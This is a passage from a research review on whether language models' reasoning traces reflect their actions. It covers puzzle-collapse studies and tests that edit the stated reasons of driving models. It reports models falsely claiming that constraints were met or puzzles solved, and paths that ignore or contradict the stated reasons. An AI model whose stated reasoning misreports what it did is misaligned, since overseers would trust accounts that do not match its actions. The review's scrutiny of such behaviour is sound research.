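For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the experimenters also recorded where in the trace each candidate solution appeared. On easy puzzles, the correct solution often came early and incorrect ones followed. On medium puzzles, the incorrect candidates tended to come first. On hard puzzles, no candidate was correct. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy fell over the course of the trace with one to four disks, rose slightly with five to seven, and stayed near zero with eight or more.

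Shojaee and colleagues call the first pattern "overthinking", but their method exaggerates it. Their program keeps only the first copy of each list, so when a model finds the right solution early and then confirms it several times, only the early copy counts. Any list counted later must be different, and on an easy puzzle a different list is likely to be wrong.

In a published trace for the two-disk Tower of Hanoi, Claude finds the three-move solution immediately and then repeats it six times. It may have had reason to check, since the goal description it quotes seems to be missing a disk.

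Lawsen (2025) reports in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply to Shojaee and colleagues, that models tend to go straight to the final list of moves on large puzzles. Their traces may therefore contain few candidates to analyse. This tendency might also explain part of the drop in trace length.

### The first wrong move

A solution for eight disks takes 255 moves, but the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. With ten disks (1,023 moves), it came around move 100. With twelve disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50, earlier than with ten.

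A constant error rate per move can't explain these results. With an error rate of 2%, the first error would come at about move 50 on average, but the model would solve only 53% of five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves. Claude solved nearly all of them. Something besides the number of moves must make the larger puzzles harder. For example, the model might have memorized the solutions to small ones.

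The number of moves also poorly predicts difficulty across puzzles. Claude failed at River Crossing with three pairs, often by the fourth of 11 crossings. Shojaee and colleagues suggest this is because the web contains fewer examples of that puzzle.

When DeepSeek-R1 always chose the most likely token, it solved no eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% when it sampled normally, so random sampling was not the main cause of the collapse.

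Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that errors can be concentrated in a few moves. They gave models the optimal strategy for Checker Jumping and tested each move separately. Most moves had error rates near zero, but on a few, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time on larger boards. The hard moves mostly differed between models. Sampling more answers and taking a vote doesn't help if a model is consistently wrong about a move.

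### When the model is given the algorithm

Shojaee and colleagues claim that models did no better when the prompt contained an algorithm for the puzzle. They tested this on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as it did without the algorithm. They conclude that the models have trouble both finding a strategy and executing its steps.

For Checker Jumping, the published algorithm doesn't support that conclusion. It tries each possible move in turn and backtracks when it gets stuck, so a model that followed it would still have to search for the solution and write out many failed attempts.

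The Tower of Hanoi algorithm determines every move. But it is a textbook procedure, and Claude wrote it out in its two-disk trace without being given it, so including it in the prompt may have added nothing. The result still shows that a model can be given the right procedure and fail to carry it out for 255 moves.

Lawsen's own experiment supports the same conclusion. He asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and nearly all the programs were correct, though he acknowledges that he ran too few trials for strong statistics. Writing such a program shows that a model knows the procedure, but a computer executes the 32,767 moves.

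### Output limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen's main objection is that long solutions may not fit in the output. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks but not for 13. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the larger sizes. But the limit can't explain failures with eight disks, because that solution needs only about 2,600 tokens.

Lawsen replies that models may stop early to keep their output short, and cites one that reads "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". However, stopping early would not explain the wrong moves that Shojaee and colleagues report well before the end of the list.

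An independent replication is also evidence against output length as the main cause. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. It still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, with trouble starting at four disks. The pair usually made legal moves but got stuck in loops, much like the fine-tuned planners that wrote executable plans without reaching the goal.

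The critics were right about River Crossing. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so the original study by Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong on unsolvable puzzles. They now use at most five pairs and point out that their models already failed with three. Not all models of the time did, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs and a two-person boat.

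Gemini 2.5 Pro also solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four. This case is easier than its size suggests, because one pair can ferry the others across, one pair at a time, so that every actor is always with the right agent. The solution repeats this routine for 197 crossings. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where no such simple routine works.

Lawsen also points out that the Blocks World prompt asks for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a valid one. The simulator accepts any valid solution, so models may have spent effort on a requirement that didn't affect their score.

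### What newer models have done

With help, newer models have solved much larger Checker Jumping puzzles. The models that Shojaee and colleagues tested had collapsed by four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves. Pushkin and Abbé report that GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 16 of each colour (288 moves) in every run and with 17 (323 moves) in 80% of runs.

GPT-5.2 did this over many separate calls, not in a single trace. The prompt supplied the optimal strategy, and a program called the model several times for each move. The program accepted the move if the answers agreed. Otherwise, the model wrote out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and the one before it, and the program took a vote on the next move. Writing out further moves before committing to one made o4-mini slightly less accurate on easy moves but more accurate on the hardest ones.

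Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and four other models on nine puzzles without such help. They report that accuracy still drops sharply beyond a certain puzzle size, often by more than 50%, and that longer reasoning doesn't reliably prevent the drop.

One would expect accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi to drop sharply even for a model that follows the algorithm, because the number of moves roughly doubles with each disk. A model that executed each move with 99.9% accuracy would solve 77% of puzzles with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. An abrupt collapse is therefore not necessarily a sign of pattern matching, though some interpret it that way because they expect real algorithmic reasoning to get worse gradually.

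The programs that verify solutions may also need checking. The published verifier for Checker Jumping accepts a jump over a checker of the same colour, which the rules forbid. This error could only raise scores, so it doesn't explain their collapse.

The frontier results on PDDL problems also suggest that the 2025 thresholds may not be permanent. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy collapsed at 30 blocks in the Blocks World test, while Gemini 3.1 Pro later solved most of a set of Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The two tests differ in format, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

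### When the trace and the plan disagree

Shojaee and colleagues publish one River Crossing trace in enough detail to compare its claims with the plan. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has to bring two actors (a1 and a2) and their agents (A1 and A2) across in a boat for two. Its final plan is:

| Crossing | In the boat | Left bank afterwards | Right bank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1, A1 | a2, A2 | a1, A1 |
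| 2 | A1 | a2, A1, A2 | a1 |
| 3 | a2, A2 | A1 | a1, a2, A2 |
| 4 | A2 | A1, A2 | a1, a2 |
| 5 | A1, A2 | – | Everyone |

After the third crossing, a1 is with A2 while A1 is on the other side, which breaks the rule that no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. Claude nevertheless concludes that the rule was never broken. It had written the positions correctly after each crossing but applied the rule to them incorrectly. A program that checked those positions against the rule would have caught the mistake.

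Claude also makes the opposite mistake in the trace, rejecting three legal openings as violations of the rule, including the first two crossings of the plan it finally submits. That plan could have worked if A1 and A2 had made the third crossing instead.

*BeyondBench* (2025) gives a similar example from Qwen3-4B with thinking turned off. The model makes an illegal move at step 23 of a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi and continues for 40 more steps, and its output ends with the statement that all the disks are on the target peg.

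With the travel-planning runs described earlier, there are examples of at least three kinds of disagreement:

| What the model writes about a constraint | What a checker finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It is met | The plan breaks it | The final River Crossing plan; the Charleston trip without a Chinese restaurant |
| It is broken | The moves are legal | The three rejected River Crossing openings |
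| Nothing | The plan meets it | The remaining budget for the trip to Appleton |

These examples don't show how often each kind occurs. Shojaee and colleagues report how many candidate solutions are correct, but not how often a model's output includes a false claim that a rule is satisfied. The travel-planning study gives no rate for such false claims or for unmentioned constraints.

In question-answering experiments, Kambhampati and colleagues split each question into smaller ones with checkable answers. The models gave a "large number" of correct final answers after incorrect steps, but the position paper doesn't report the rate. The maze experiments provide rates for planning, but their traces were in A* notation, so the rates may not apply to free-text traces.

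To measure agreement in free text, one would have to record for each constraint whether the model declares it met, declares it broken or doesn't mention it, and compare this with the checker's result. The percentage of true declarations would not be enough. If 95% of an agent's itineraries are within budget and it always writes "this is within budget", it will be right 95% of the time, but the sentence won't help anyone find the other 5%. A declaration is informative only if

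P(constraint met | declared met) > P(constraint met | not declared met).

Even then, the plan might not depend on the declaration, because the model could write the plan first in its trace and add an accurate declaration afterwards.

### The case against reading traces as thought

Kambhampati and colleagues accept that these tokens improve performance, but argue that researchers should stop treating them as a record of thinking. They object to the assumption that a person can read the text to learn how the model reached its answer, or whether to trust it.

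Kambhampati and colleagues also dispute that the "aha moment" in DeepSeek-R1's traces is a sign of insight, as its developers presented it. They argue that the model has no internal state that changes when it writes "aha", and that its next step differs only because one more word is in its context. This argument goes too far, because the hidden states computed for earlier tokens remain available, and the probe experiments found information about a plan's validity in such states. The word could therefore follow a real change in what the model has computed. But the word alone can't show that it does, since the model was also trained on text by many people who write "aha".

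They also question whether longer traces mean more thought. By their analysis, R1's training method spreads the reward for the final answer evenly over all the tokens, which encourages longer traces. The increase in trace length during training may then have little to do with better reasoning.

Kambhampati and colleagues have more direct evidence about readers. In one study, people who couldn't check an answer themselves saw it alone, with the model's trace, or with a summary. Both the trace and the summary made them trust the answer more, whether or not it was correct. In another study, R1's long traces were the most useful for training smaller models, but people rated them lowest for interpretability. They recommend checking the solution rather than relying on the trace, which for a plan means using a plan checker.

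Their position doesn't cover tool calls, which have real effects outside the model, and they don't object to research on how the tokens help the model itself. They also accept that some passages may correspond to real reasoning, but think readers can't rely on this correspondence.

### Why some problems need intermediate steps

The strongest argument on the other side is that a model can do only a limited amount of sequential computation for each token. A transformer, the usual type of language model, has a fixed number of layers, but some problems need a chain of dependent steps that gets longer as the problem grows. Nwadike and colleagues summarise theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal, which holds that a single pass through a fixed number of layers is not expected to solve such problems in general. An idealised transformer that can write t intermediate steps and read them back can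 carry out any computation that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do in t steps.

The content of those steps matters because information moves only upwards through the layers while the model processes a token. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only through the next token the model writes. Irrelevant text gives the model more room to compute in parallel, but it doesn't add sequential steps. This fits the arithmetic experiments, where swapped traces did not replace the calculation on long problems.

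Not every long plan needs a long trace, because the plan itself consists of written steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, a model can work out which disk to move from the move number. It moves the smallest disk on every odd-numbered move, the second smallest on moves 2, 6, 10 and so on. In Checker Jumping, however, a model that doesn't know the strategy has to look ahead before it commits to a move, which it can do in a trace. Either of the two possible first moves can lead to a solution, but checkers can't move backwards, so a wrong choice can make the goal unreachable as early as the second move.

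The theory concerns problems of unlimited size, so it doesn't predict how large a puzzle a particular model can solve without a trace. It also doesn't require the steps in a trace to be readable. A model could store intermediate results in abbreviations, mixed languages or symbols that mean nothing to a person.

DeepSeek's models give some reason to take this possibility seriously. R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone, mixed English and Chinese in its traces. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, further training on carefully selected English traces made the traces easier to read but lowered accuracy, and nobody showed that it made the steps more valid.

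## Whether actions follow the stated reasoning: tests on driving models

Comparing a model's written reasoning with its plan, as in the River Crossing trace and the travel-planning runs, can't show whether the plan depended on the reasoning. Researchers have tested for this dependence in driving models by editing the reasoning text. These vision-language-action models take in camera images, write a short reason such as "slow down for the pedestrian", and then output a path for the next few seconds.

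A researcher can replace the written reason, keep the images and other inputs the same, and have the model recompute its path. Because the path is a list of positions, the researcher can measure the change in metres. A plan checker that reports only "valid" or "invalid" would miss most small changes.

Many of these models also receive the car's speed, its recent positions and a navigation instruction. These inputs are strong predictors of the path, because over three seconds a car mostly continues what it was already doing. A model could produce a good path from them without using its written reasoning, or even the images.

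### Training with and without the reasoning

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested whether driving models act on their stated reasoning by training models with some of the information missing. They built DriveMind, a set of about 50,000 examples from nuPlan, a collection of recorded real-world drives. Each example contains camera images, a written reason, the path the human driver took, and a text, called the "priors", that gives the car's state, past positions and navigation goal. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasons after seeing the driver's path, so the models learned to imitate explanations of decisions the driver had already made.

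The main experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that accepts images. Song and colleagues tested each trained version on 200 scenarios of each of 14 types. The open-loop score compares the predicted path with the human driver's. For the closed-loop score, a simulated car follows the model's predictions while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. These are the results at three seconds, where higher scores are better:

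| Inputs | Writes reasoning | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and all priors | Yes | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| Images and all priors | No | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| All priors, no images | No | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| Images and priors without past positions | Yes | 82.82 | 87.93 | 5.09% |
| Images and navigation goal only | Yes | 57.70 | 81.32 | 5.27% |
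| Images only | Yes | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |

Removing the reasoning, or both the reasoning and the images, made almost no difference. Removing the priors lowered the open-loop score by 38 points, mostly because the model no longer had the past positions and vehicle state. Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't cause the plan.

The scores support a narrower conclusion, that this test leaves almost no room for reasoning to help, because a model that cannot see the road already scores above 92. Reasoning might matter more when the priors are missing and the model has to work from the images. Testing this would require comparing the last row of the table with a model that also gets only images but writes no reasoning, which the main results don't include.

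Reinforcement learning did not change this pattern. Song and colleagues applied GRPO with rewards for predicting the right positions and speeds and for using the required format. The scores of the model that already wrote reasoning fell slightly, to 92.25 and 91.74. When they applied GRPO directly to the pretrained model with priors, its open-loop score rose from 31.5 to 77.8. Without priors, the score ended at 27.8, which they describe as far below the pretrained model's. The model trained without priors had a higher closed-loop score than the pretrained model, at 55.4 against 37.0, but it collided about twice as often.

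### When the history and the images disagree

In a more direct test, Song and colleagues took a model they had already trained and mirrored the car's past positions in its input, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. They did not change the images. The planned manoeuvre also switched direction. But in every output they inspected from the GRPO-trained model, the written reason still gave the direction that fitted the images, so the model argued for a left turn while planning a right turn.

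They also added a false sideways speed to the vehicle's state, equal to a tenth of its forward speed. At 10 metres per second, this would imply a sideways shift of 3 metres over three seconds. On average, the end of the planned path moved 2.17 times as far as the false speed implied, so the model amplified the error rather than using the images to correct it.

Song and colleagues' analysis of attention is weaker evidence. Attention weights describe how strongly a model draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one. While the model wrote the path, 27.0% of the attention in its final layer went to the priors, 19.4% to the reasoning and 1.8% to the images. The reasoning's share is substantial, and in the shallow and middle layers it was larger than the priors' share, so these results are weak support for the researchers' claim of an almost complete disconnect between reasoning and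 planning. A model can also attend to a passage without its meaning affecting the output.

### Measuring how far an edited sentence moves the path

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) at KAIST, a university in South Korea, measured how editing a model's stated reason affects its path. They tested four models: AutoVLA, ORION, and two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo. Each model wrote its reason, the researchers edited it, and the same model computed a path from the edited text.

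If the original path has positions w₁, …, w_H and the new one has positions w′₁, …, w′_H, then

average displacement = (1/H) × Σᵢ ‖wᵢ − w′ᵢ‖

final displacement = ‖w_H − w′_H‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two positions. Suppose the original path reaches points 5, 10 and 15 metres straight ahead, and the new one reaches 5, 9 and 12 metres at the same times. The distances are 0, 1 and 3 metres, so the average displacement is 1.33 metres and the final displacement is 3 metres. Researchers normally use these measures to compare a model's path with a human driver's. Here both paths come from the same model.

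A model might also react to a change in wording that leaves the meaning alone. To allow for this, Manalu and colleagues had another language model paraphrase each reason and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

effect of edit T = D(path after T, original path) − D(path after paraphrase, original path),

where D is either displacement measure. If the paraphrase in the example moved the path by 0.33 metres on average, the edit's effect would be 1 metre. An effect can be negative if the paraphrase moves the path further than the edit does.

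The edits differ in how much text they leave and what it means. Applied to the reason "move left because a truck blocks the right side", they would look roughly like this:

| Edit | Text after the edit |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase (the control) | "Go a little to the left, since there is a truck in the way on the right" |
| Reversal, written by a language model | "Move right because a truck blocks the left side" |
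| Negation, from a fixed template | "The way ahead is clear, so there is no need to move left" |
| Swap | The decision from another scene, such as "speed up to follow the car ahead" |
| Filler | Meaningless punctuation of the same length |
| Deletion | Nothing |

Manalu and colleagues also blanked the camera images and measured how far this moved each model's path. They then compared the effects of the text edits with this distance.

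### What the four models did

The models ran on two collections of real driving scenes, DriveLM with 799 and PhysicalAI-AV with 349. These are the effects in metres of average displacement, after subtracting the effect of the paraphrase. The last column gives the displacement from blanking the cameras:

| Model and scenes | Deletion | Filler | Swap | Reversal | Negation | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
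| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

Among changes to the reasoning text, removing it or making it meaningless moved AutoVLA's path the most. Reversing the stated decision moved the path 8% to 10% as much as blanking the cameras did, so the content had some effect. But deleting the reason moved the path more than twice as much as reversing the decision. ORION's path moved no further when the decision was reversed than when the text was paraphrased.

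Alpamayo-1.5 was the only model that responded clearly to all three changes of meaning. Reversing the decision had the largest effect, equal to 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Manalu and colleagues consider this weak.

The percentage is hard to interpret because removing all visual information is a drastic change, and a model that followed the edited text would not necessarily move its path as far. If the original decision was to move half a metre to the left, a perfect reversal would move the end of the path by only one metre. Judging whether 0.639 metres is large or small would require an estimate of how far the path should have moved if the model had followed the new sentence. The average final displacement was 2.09 metres, about the width of a car. These figures also measure only distance, so they don't show whether the paths moved in the direction the edited text described.

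Deleting the stated reason changed Alpamayo-1.5's path hardly more than paraphrasing it did, so the path didn't seem to depend on having a reason. A false reason did affect the path. This may be because the text usually repeats information the model has already extracted from the images, so deleting it removes little, but a false reason adds information that conflicts with them.

Results from a separate set of unusual driving scenes fit this explanation. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), researchers removed the reasoning from four models. Planning improved slightly for Alpamayo 1.5, its successor Alpamayo 2 and AutoVLA, and got slightly worse for OneVL. The researchers conclude that the two Alpamayo models make little use of the content of their reasoning when they compute a path. Together with the KAIST results, this is stronger evidence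 that the models can do without their reasoning than that they always ignore it.

### Agreement and dependence

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited reasons matched the paths. They selected scenes in which a model wrote that it would move or turn left or right, and recorded which side its path ended on:

| Model and scenes | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
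| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

AutoVLA usually drove in the direction it stated, while Alpamayo's stated direction matched its actual direction no better than chance. This table alone suggests that AutoVLA follows its reasoning more faithfully, but edits that changed the meaning affected Alpamayo-1.5 more than AutoVLA, which suggests the opposite.

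These findings are compatible because a reason can agree with a path, meaning it describes the path correctly, even if the path doesn't depend on it. This can happen when the reason and the path both come from the same source. For example, AutoVLA receives a driving instruction. If the instruction is to turn left, the model can write "turn left" and plan a left turn without using what it wrote to plan the turn.

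The way agreement is measured may partly explain how a model's path can depend on its stated reasoning without agreeing with it. If the road bends to the right, a car that moves slightly left within its lane still ends up to the right of where it was heading. Alpamayo often writes about such small sideways movements. For version 1.5, the median end points of its "left" and "right" paths differed by only 0.01 metres, compared with 7.06 metres for AutoVLA on DriveLM. Some of the 84 apparent contradictions may therefore come from curves in the road. Alpamayo's reasons may also affect its speed more than its direction. The edits changed decisions about both, and the published averages don't separate them.

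ORION shows more clearly that a model's path can agree with its text without depending on it. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested ORION in CARLA, a driving simulator that also supplied its training data. The speed change in ORION's written decision agreed with the one in its path in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation. But when the researchers replaced the text with a statement that a pedestrian was blocking the lane and the car should stop, ORION drove faster, averaging 8.17 metres per second instead of 6.45.

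One of ORION's own texts did make it slow down, shortening its predicted path by an average of 0.43 metres over three seconds, although the text recommended keeping the current speed. With the words in random order, the effect was 0.42 metres. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced every word with "depicts", which appeared in all of ORION's texts on that road, the effect grew to 0.82 metres. ORION's path does respond to the text, but the response has little to do with the text's meaning, so an experimenter who had only deleted the text could easily have mistaken the effect for reasoning.

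Another test checks whether the stated reason depends on the scene. Manalu and colleagues erased the object named in a model's reason from the images and ran the model again. The new reasons never described the erased object as still present, so they did depend on the images. But the path didn't always follow the new reason. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would move right because of a stopped truck. After the edit, it wrote that it would move left because of another vehicle, yet its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

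### Alpamayo before and after further reinforcement learning

The two Alpamayo models share an architecture in which one part writes a single sentence and a separate part computes the path from that sentence and the images. According to Manalu and colleagues, the only difference is that Alpamayo-R1 was trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, while Alpamayo-1.5 had reinforcement learning afterward.

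The later version responded more consistently to changes of meaning. The effect of a reversal rose from 0.48 to 0.64 metres, that of a negation from 0.10 to 0.60, and that of a swapped decision from 0.07 to 0.48. Deleting the text mattered less than before. Nguyen and colleagues also found stronger effects in version 1.5, and they credit its reinforcement learning, which specifically rewarded agreement between reason and action. (In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), researchers train a driving model with a similar aim.)

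If the reward did cause the difference, it changed how much the actions depend on the reasoning without improving agreement on direction, which stayed near 50%. But Nguyen and colleagues write that version 1.5 also has a stronger base model and more training data, which contradicts the claim that only the reinforcement learning differs. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes the earlier version, Alpamayo-R1, as trained with reinforcement learning, but both groups that tested the released weights treat them as trained without it, so the released model may not match the published method.

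The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues describe the effects in Alpamayo-R1 as three to five times weaker, but their averages give ratios of about 8 for a false reason about a pedestrian, 6 for one about a stopped car, and 1.6 for an instruction to accelerate.

### Five false reasons in one scene

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, reached a different conclusion about Alpamayo-1.5. In a single scene where the car accelerates straight ahead through a green light, they replaced the model's own reason with five others: slow down for a pedestrian, brake for a red light, accelerate, turn left, and turn right. If the model used the reason, the five paths should have spread out.

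Chembu and colleagues saw no effect of the stated reasons on Alpamayo-1.5's actions, even when they hid the images, the car's past movement, or both. The actions of another driving model, OpenREAD, did not follow the reasons when it had the images, but began to follow them when the images were hidden. They followed the reasons most closely when the car's past movement was hidden too.

This test differs from the KAIST experiment in ways that could explain the disagreement:

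| | Manalu and colleagues | Chembu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 | 349 from PhysicalAI-AV | One from nuScenes |
| Text | Edited versions of the model's own reason | Five new reasons |
| Measure | Displacement in metres | Visible spread of the five paths |
| Control for wording | Paraphrase | None described |

An effect found by averaging over hundreds of scenes may not appear in a particular scene. The effect may come mainly from scenes in which the right action is unclear, and an open junction with a green light is probably not one of them. A modest shift could also be hard to see in a plot of several paths. Chembu and colleagues call their result an existence proof, which is fair because it shows that Alpamayo-1.5 can ignore a false reason but not how often it does.

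The result with both images and past movement hidden is stranger, because the inserted reason was then almost the only information left about what the car should do. A model that had learned to rely on vision might still not use it, but the text may also have failed to reach the part of the model that computes the path. The KAIST experiment and *VLADriveBench* both show that text can reach that part of Alpamayo-1.5.

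A larger test in *CausalDriveBench* also suggests that Alpamayo-1.5 responds to text in some way. The prompt described a change to the scene, such as a pedestrian stepping onto the crosswalk, and asked for a new path and a yes-or-no answer about the consequences. Across 1,000 cases, ORION's path stayed essentially the same 98.7% of the time and Alpamayo-1.5's 34.0% of the time. Alpamayo-1.5's path clearly changed in the right direction in only 16.8% of cases. However, the test measured whether models follow a description in the prompt, and a model may treat its own reasoning differently.

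Chembu and colleagues also compared 13 models and found almost no correlation between how well they answered questions about causes in a scene and how accurately they predicted the car's path. This comparison can't show whether any one model uses its reasoning, because testing that requires changing the reasoning within that model.

### False reasons on an empty road

The strongest evidence that Alpamayo-1.5 acts on its stated reasons comes from the simulator. On an empty road, Nguyen and colleagues replaced its reason at every step with a false one, that it should stop for a car blocking the lane. After 5.9 seconds, the car had travelled 20.1 metres less than it did with the model's own reasons. With a false reason about a pedestrian, it travelled 14.9 metres less. As a check on the method, they also replaced the model's own sentence with an identical one, which left the predicted path unchanged.

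These effects were in the direction the text called for, which the KAIST displacement figures can't show. On another empty road, Alpamayo-1.5 got stuck in all four trials while its stated reasons mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When the experimenters inserted a sentence saying the road was clear, the model completed the route every time.

Alpamayo was trained on real-world images, however, while CARLA's are computer-generated. Nguyen and colleagues expect the unfamiliar images to influence the model less and the text to influence it more, so they treat their effect sizes as upper bounds. The KAIST experiment still found an effect with the kind of scenes Alpamayo was built for, so unfamiliar images can't be the whole explanation.

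How clearly the model can see an obstacle also matters. Nguyen and colleagues put obstacles on the simulated road and inserted a sentence saying that the way was clear. The car always stopped without this sentence, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The sentence had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. The text seems to influence the car more when the visual evidence is weak, which may also be why it had no effect at a single well-lit junction.

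Their measure of agreement would not have detected this influence. When Alpamayo-1.5 was 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car ahead in its lane, its text and path agreed only 13% of the time. By then the model's car had often slowed to a crawl, but the instruction in its text was still to slow down. This difference in timing largely explains the disagreement.

### Influence is not feasibility

Displacement measures how much the text influences the path. It doesn't measure whether the path is safe or feasible, as Manalu and colleagues point out. A path can move two metres and remain on a clear road, or move 30 centimetres and hit a kerb. Planning scores have the opposite limitation. Song and colleagues replaced the decision in their model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and the open-loop score changed only from 92.56 to 92.39. But some paths may have moved without becoming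 much better or worse. (Manalu and colleagues write that the DriveMind study never edited the reasoning of a fixed model, but this was such an edit.)

Making the stated reasoning influence actions more is not always better. The crashes happened because Alpamayo-1.5 acted on a false sentence. A model that ignored the sentence and braked would have been less faithful but safer. Similarly, in the three-block example, VAL would reject the plan of a model that faithfully followed the altered trace. Nguyen and colleagues describe a trade-off between a reason that actually explains the action and a model that withstands errors in its reasoning. A reliable check on the reason before the model uses it to plan the path could reduce this conflict.

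The driving results may not carry over to models that plan in text. Alpamayo writes one sentence, and a separate component with its own access to the images computes the path. In a text planner, the same process writes the trace and then the plan, and a long trace can hold intermediate results that the model needs later. AutoVLA also uses one process for both. A driving model can also predict much of a three-second path from the car's current motion, but a model planning in Blocksworld has nothing comparable from which to predict the next 30 actions. A text planner might therefore depend on its trace more than these driving models do. On small or familiar problems, it might depend on the trace less, because it could recall the plan.

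The KAIST method would transfer more easily than the results. An experimenter could reverse one claim in a Blocksworld trace, paraphrase the same claim as a control, and have the model write a plan after each version. Checking the plans with VAL would show how often each edit made a valid plan invalid. The experimenter would also have to compare the plans' actions, because a plan can change completely and still be valid.

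## Rewarding, checking and enforcing the reasoning

If a model's plan doesn't have to follow from its reasoning, the model can write down a constraint and still break it. Developers have tried to prevent this by rewarding good reasoning during training, checking the reasoning afterward, and having a separate program enforce the constraints.

One extra rule in the three-block problem (A on B, B and C on the table, the goal B on C) shows how these methods differ. Suppose the user adds, in English, that A must never be on C because it is too heavy. The usual four-action plan puts A on the table and obeys the rule. This longer plan breaks it at the second action:

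unstack A from B; stack A on C; unstack A from C; put down A; pick up B; stack B on C.

Every action is legal in ordinary Blocksworld and the plan reaches the goal, so VAL accepts it unless someone has added the rule to the PDDL files.

### Rewarding reasoning that helps another model

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, introduce TraceLift, a training method that divides the work between two models. One writes only the reasoning. The other, the executor, reads the problem and the reasoning and writes the answer. Training changes only the first model, whose reward is

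0.5 × V + 0.5 × Q × U.

V is 1 if the executor's answer passes a checker and 0 otherwise. Q is a quality score between 0 and 1 from a third model, which receives the problem and the reasoning but not the answer. U, the uplift, is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it, each estimated from three attempts.

Suppose the checker includes the rule about A and C. Without reasoning, the executor produces an acceptable plan in one attempt out of three. Given the trace "A can't go on C, so put it on the table", it succeeds every time, so U is 2/3. With a quality score of 0.9, the reward is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. A muddled trace that raised the success rate as much but scored 0.3 for quality would get 0.6. A well-written trace that didn't change the success rate would get at most 0.5.

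When two traces are equally harmful, the formula gives the worse-written one a higher reward. If U is −1/3, for example, a trace with a quality score of 0.9 loses 0.15, while one with a score of 0.1 loses only about 0.02.

To train the quality model, Han and colleagues built 6,000 groups of traces. Each group has one good trace and several copies with planted errors, such as a missing case or a wrong operation. They then compared the full reward with a reward of V alone. These are the average percentages of correct answers over three runs:

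| Model | Code, V alone | Code, full reward | Maths, V alone | Maths, full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.3 | 54.9 | 64.7 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5 | 34.5 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9 | 68.3 | 71.5 | 72.3 |

The gains are small but appear in every row. Longer traces don't explain the gains, because near the end of training traces averaged 136 tokens with the full reward and 166 with V alone. But the tests cover only programming and mathematics, so they don't show that the method makes plans more feasible.

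Rewarding quality without uplift did not work. When the experimenters removed U and kept V and Q, the score for code fell to 51.6%, slightly below the 52.3% for V alone. They did not test V and U without Q, so the contribution of the quality score is unclear. U may help simply because it gives a steadier estimate of how often the executor succeeds than V, which depends on a single attempt. All the traces in a GRPO group share the same success rate without reasoning, so subtracting that rate would not change the advantages if the traces had equal quality scores.

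### Step labels from planning problems

A process reward model scores each step of a trace. Training one requires many steps labelled right or wrong, and these labels are expensive to collect and often wrong. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) instead generates about one million reasoning steps from PDDL problems, where a program can check each step.

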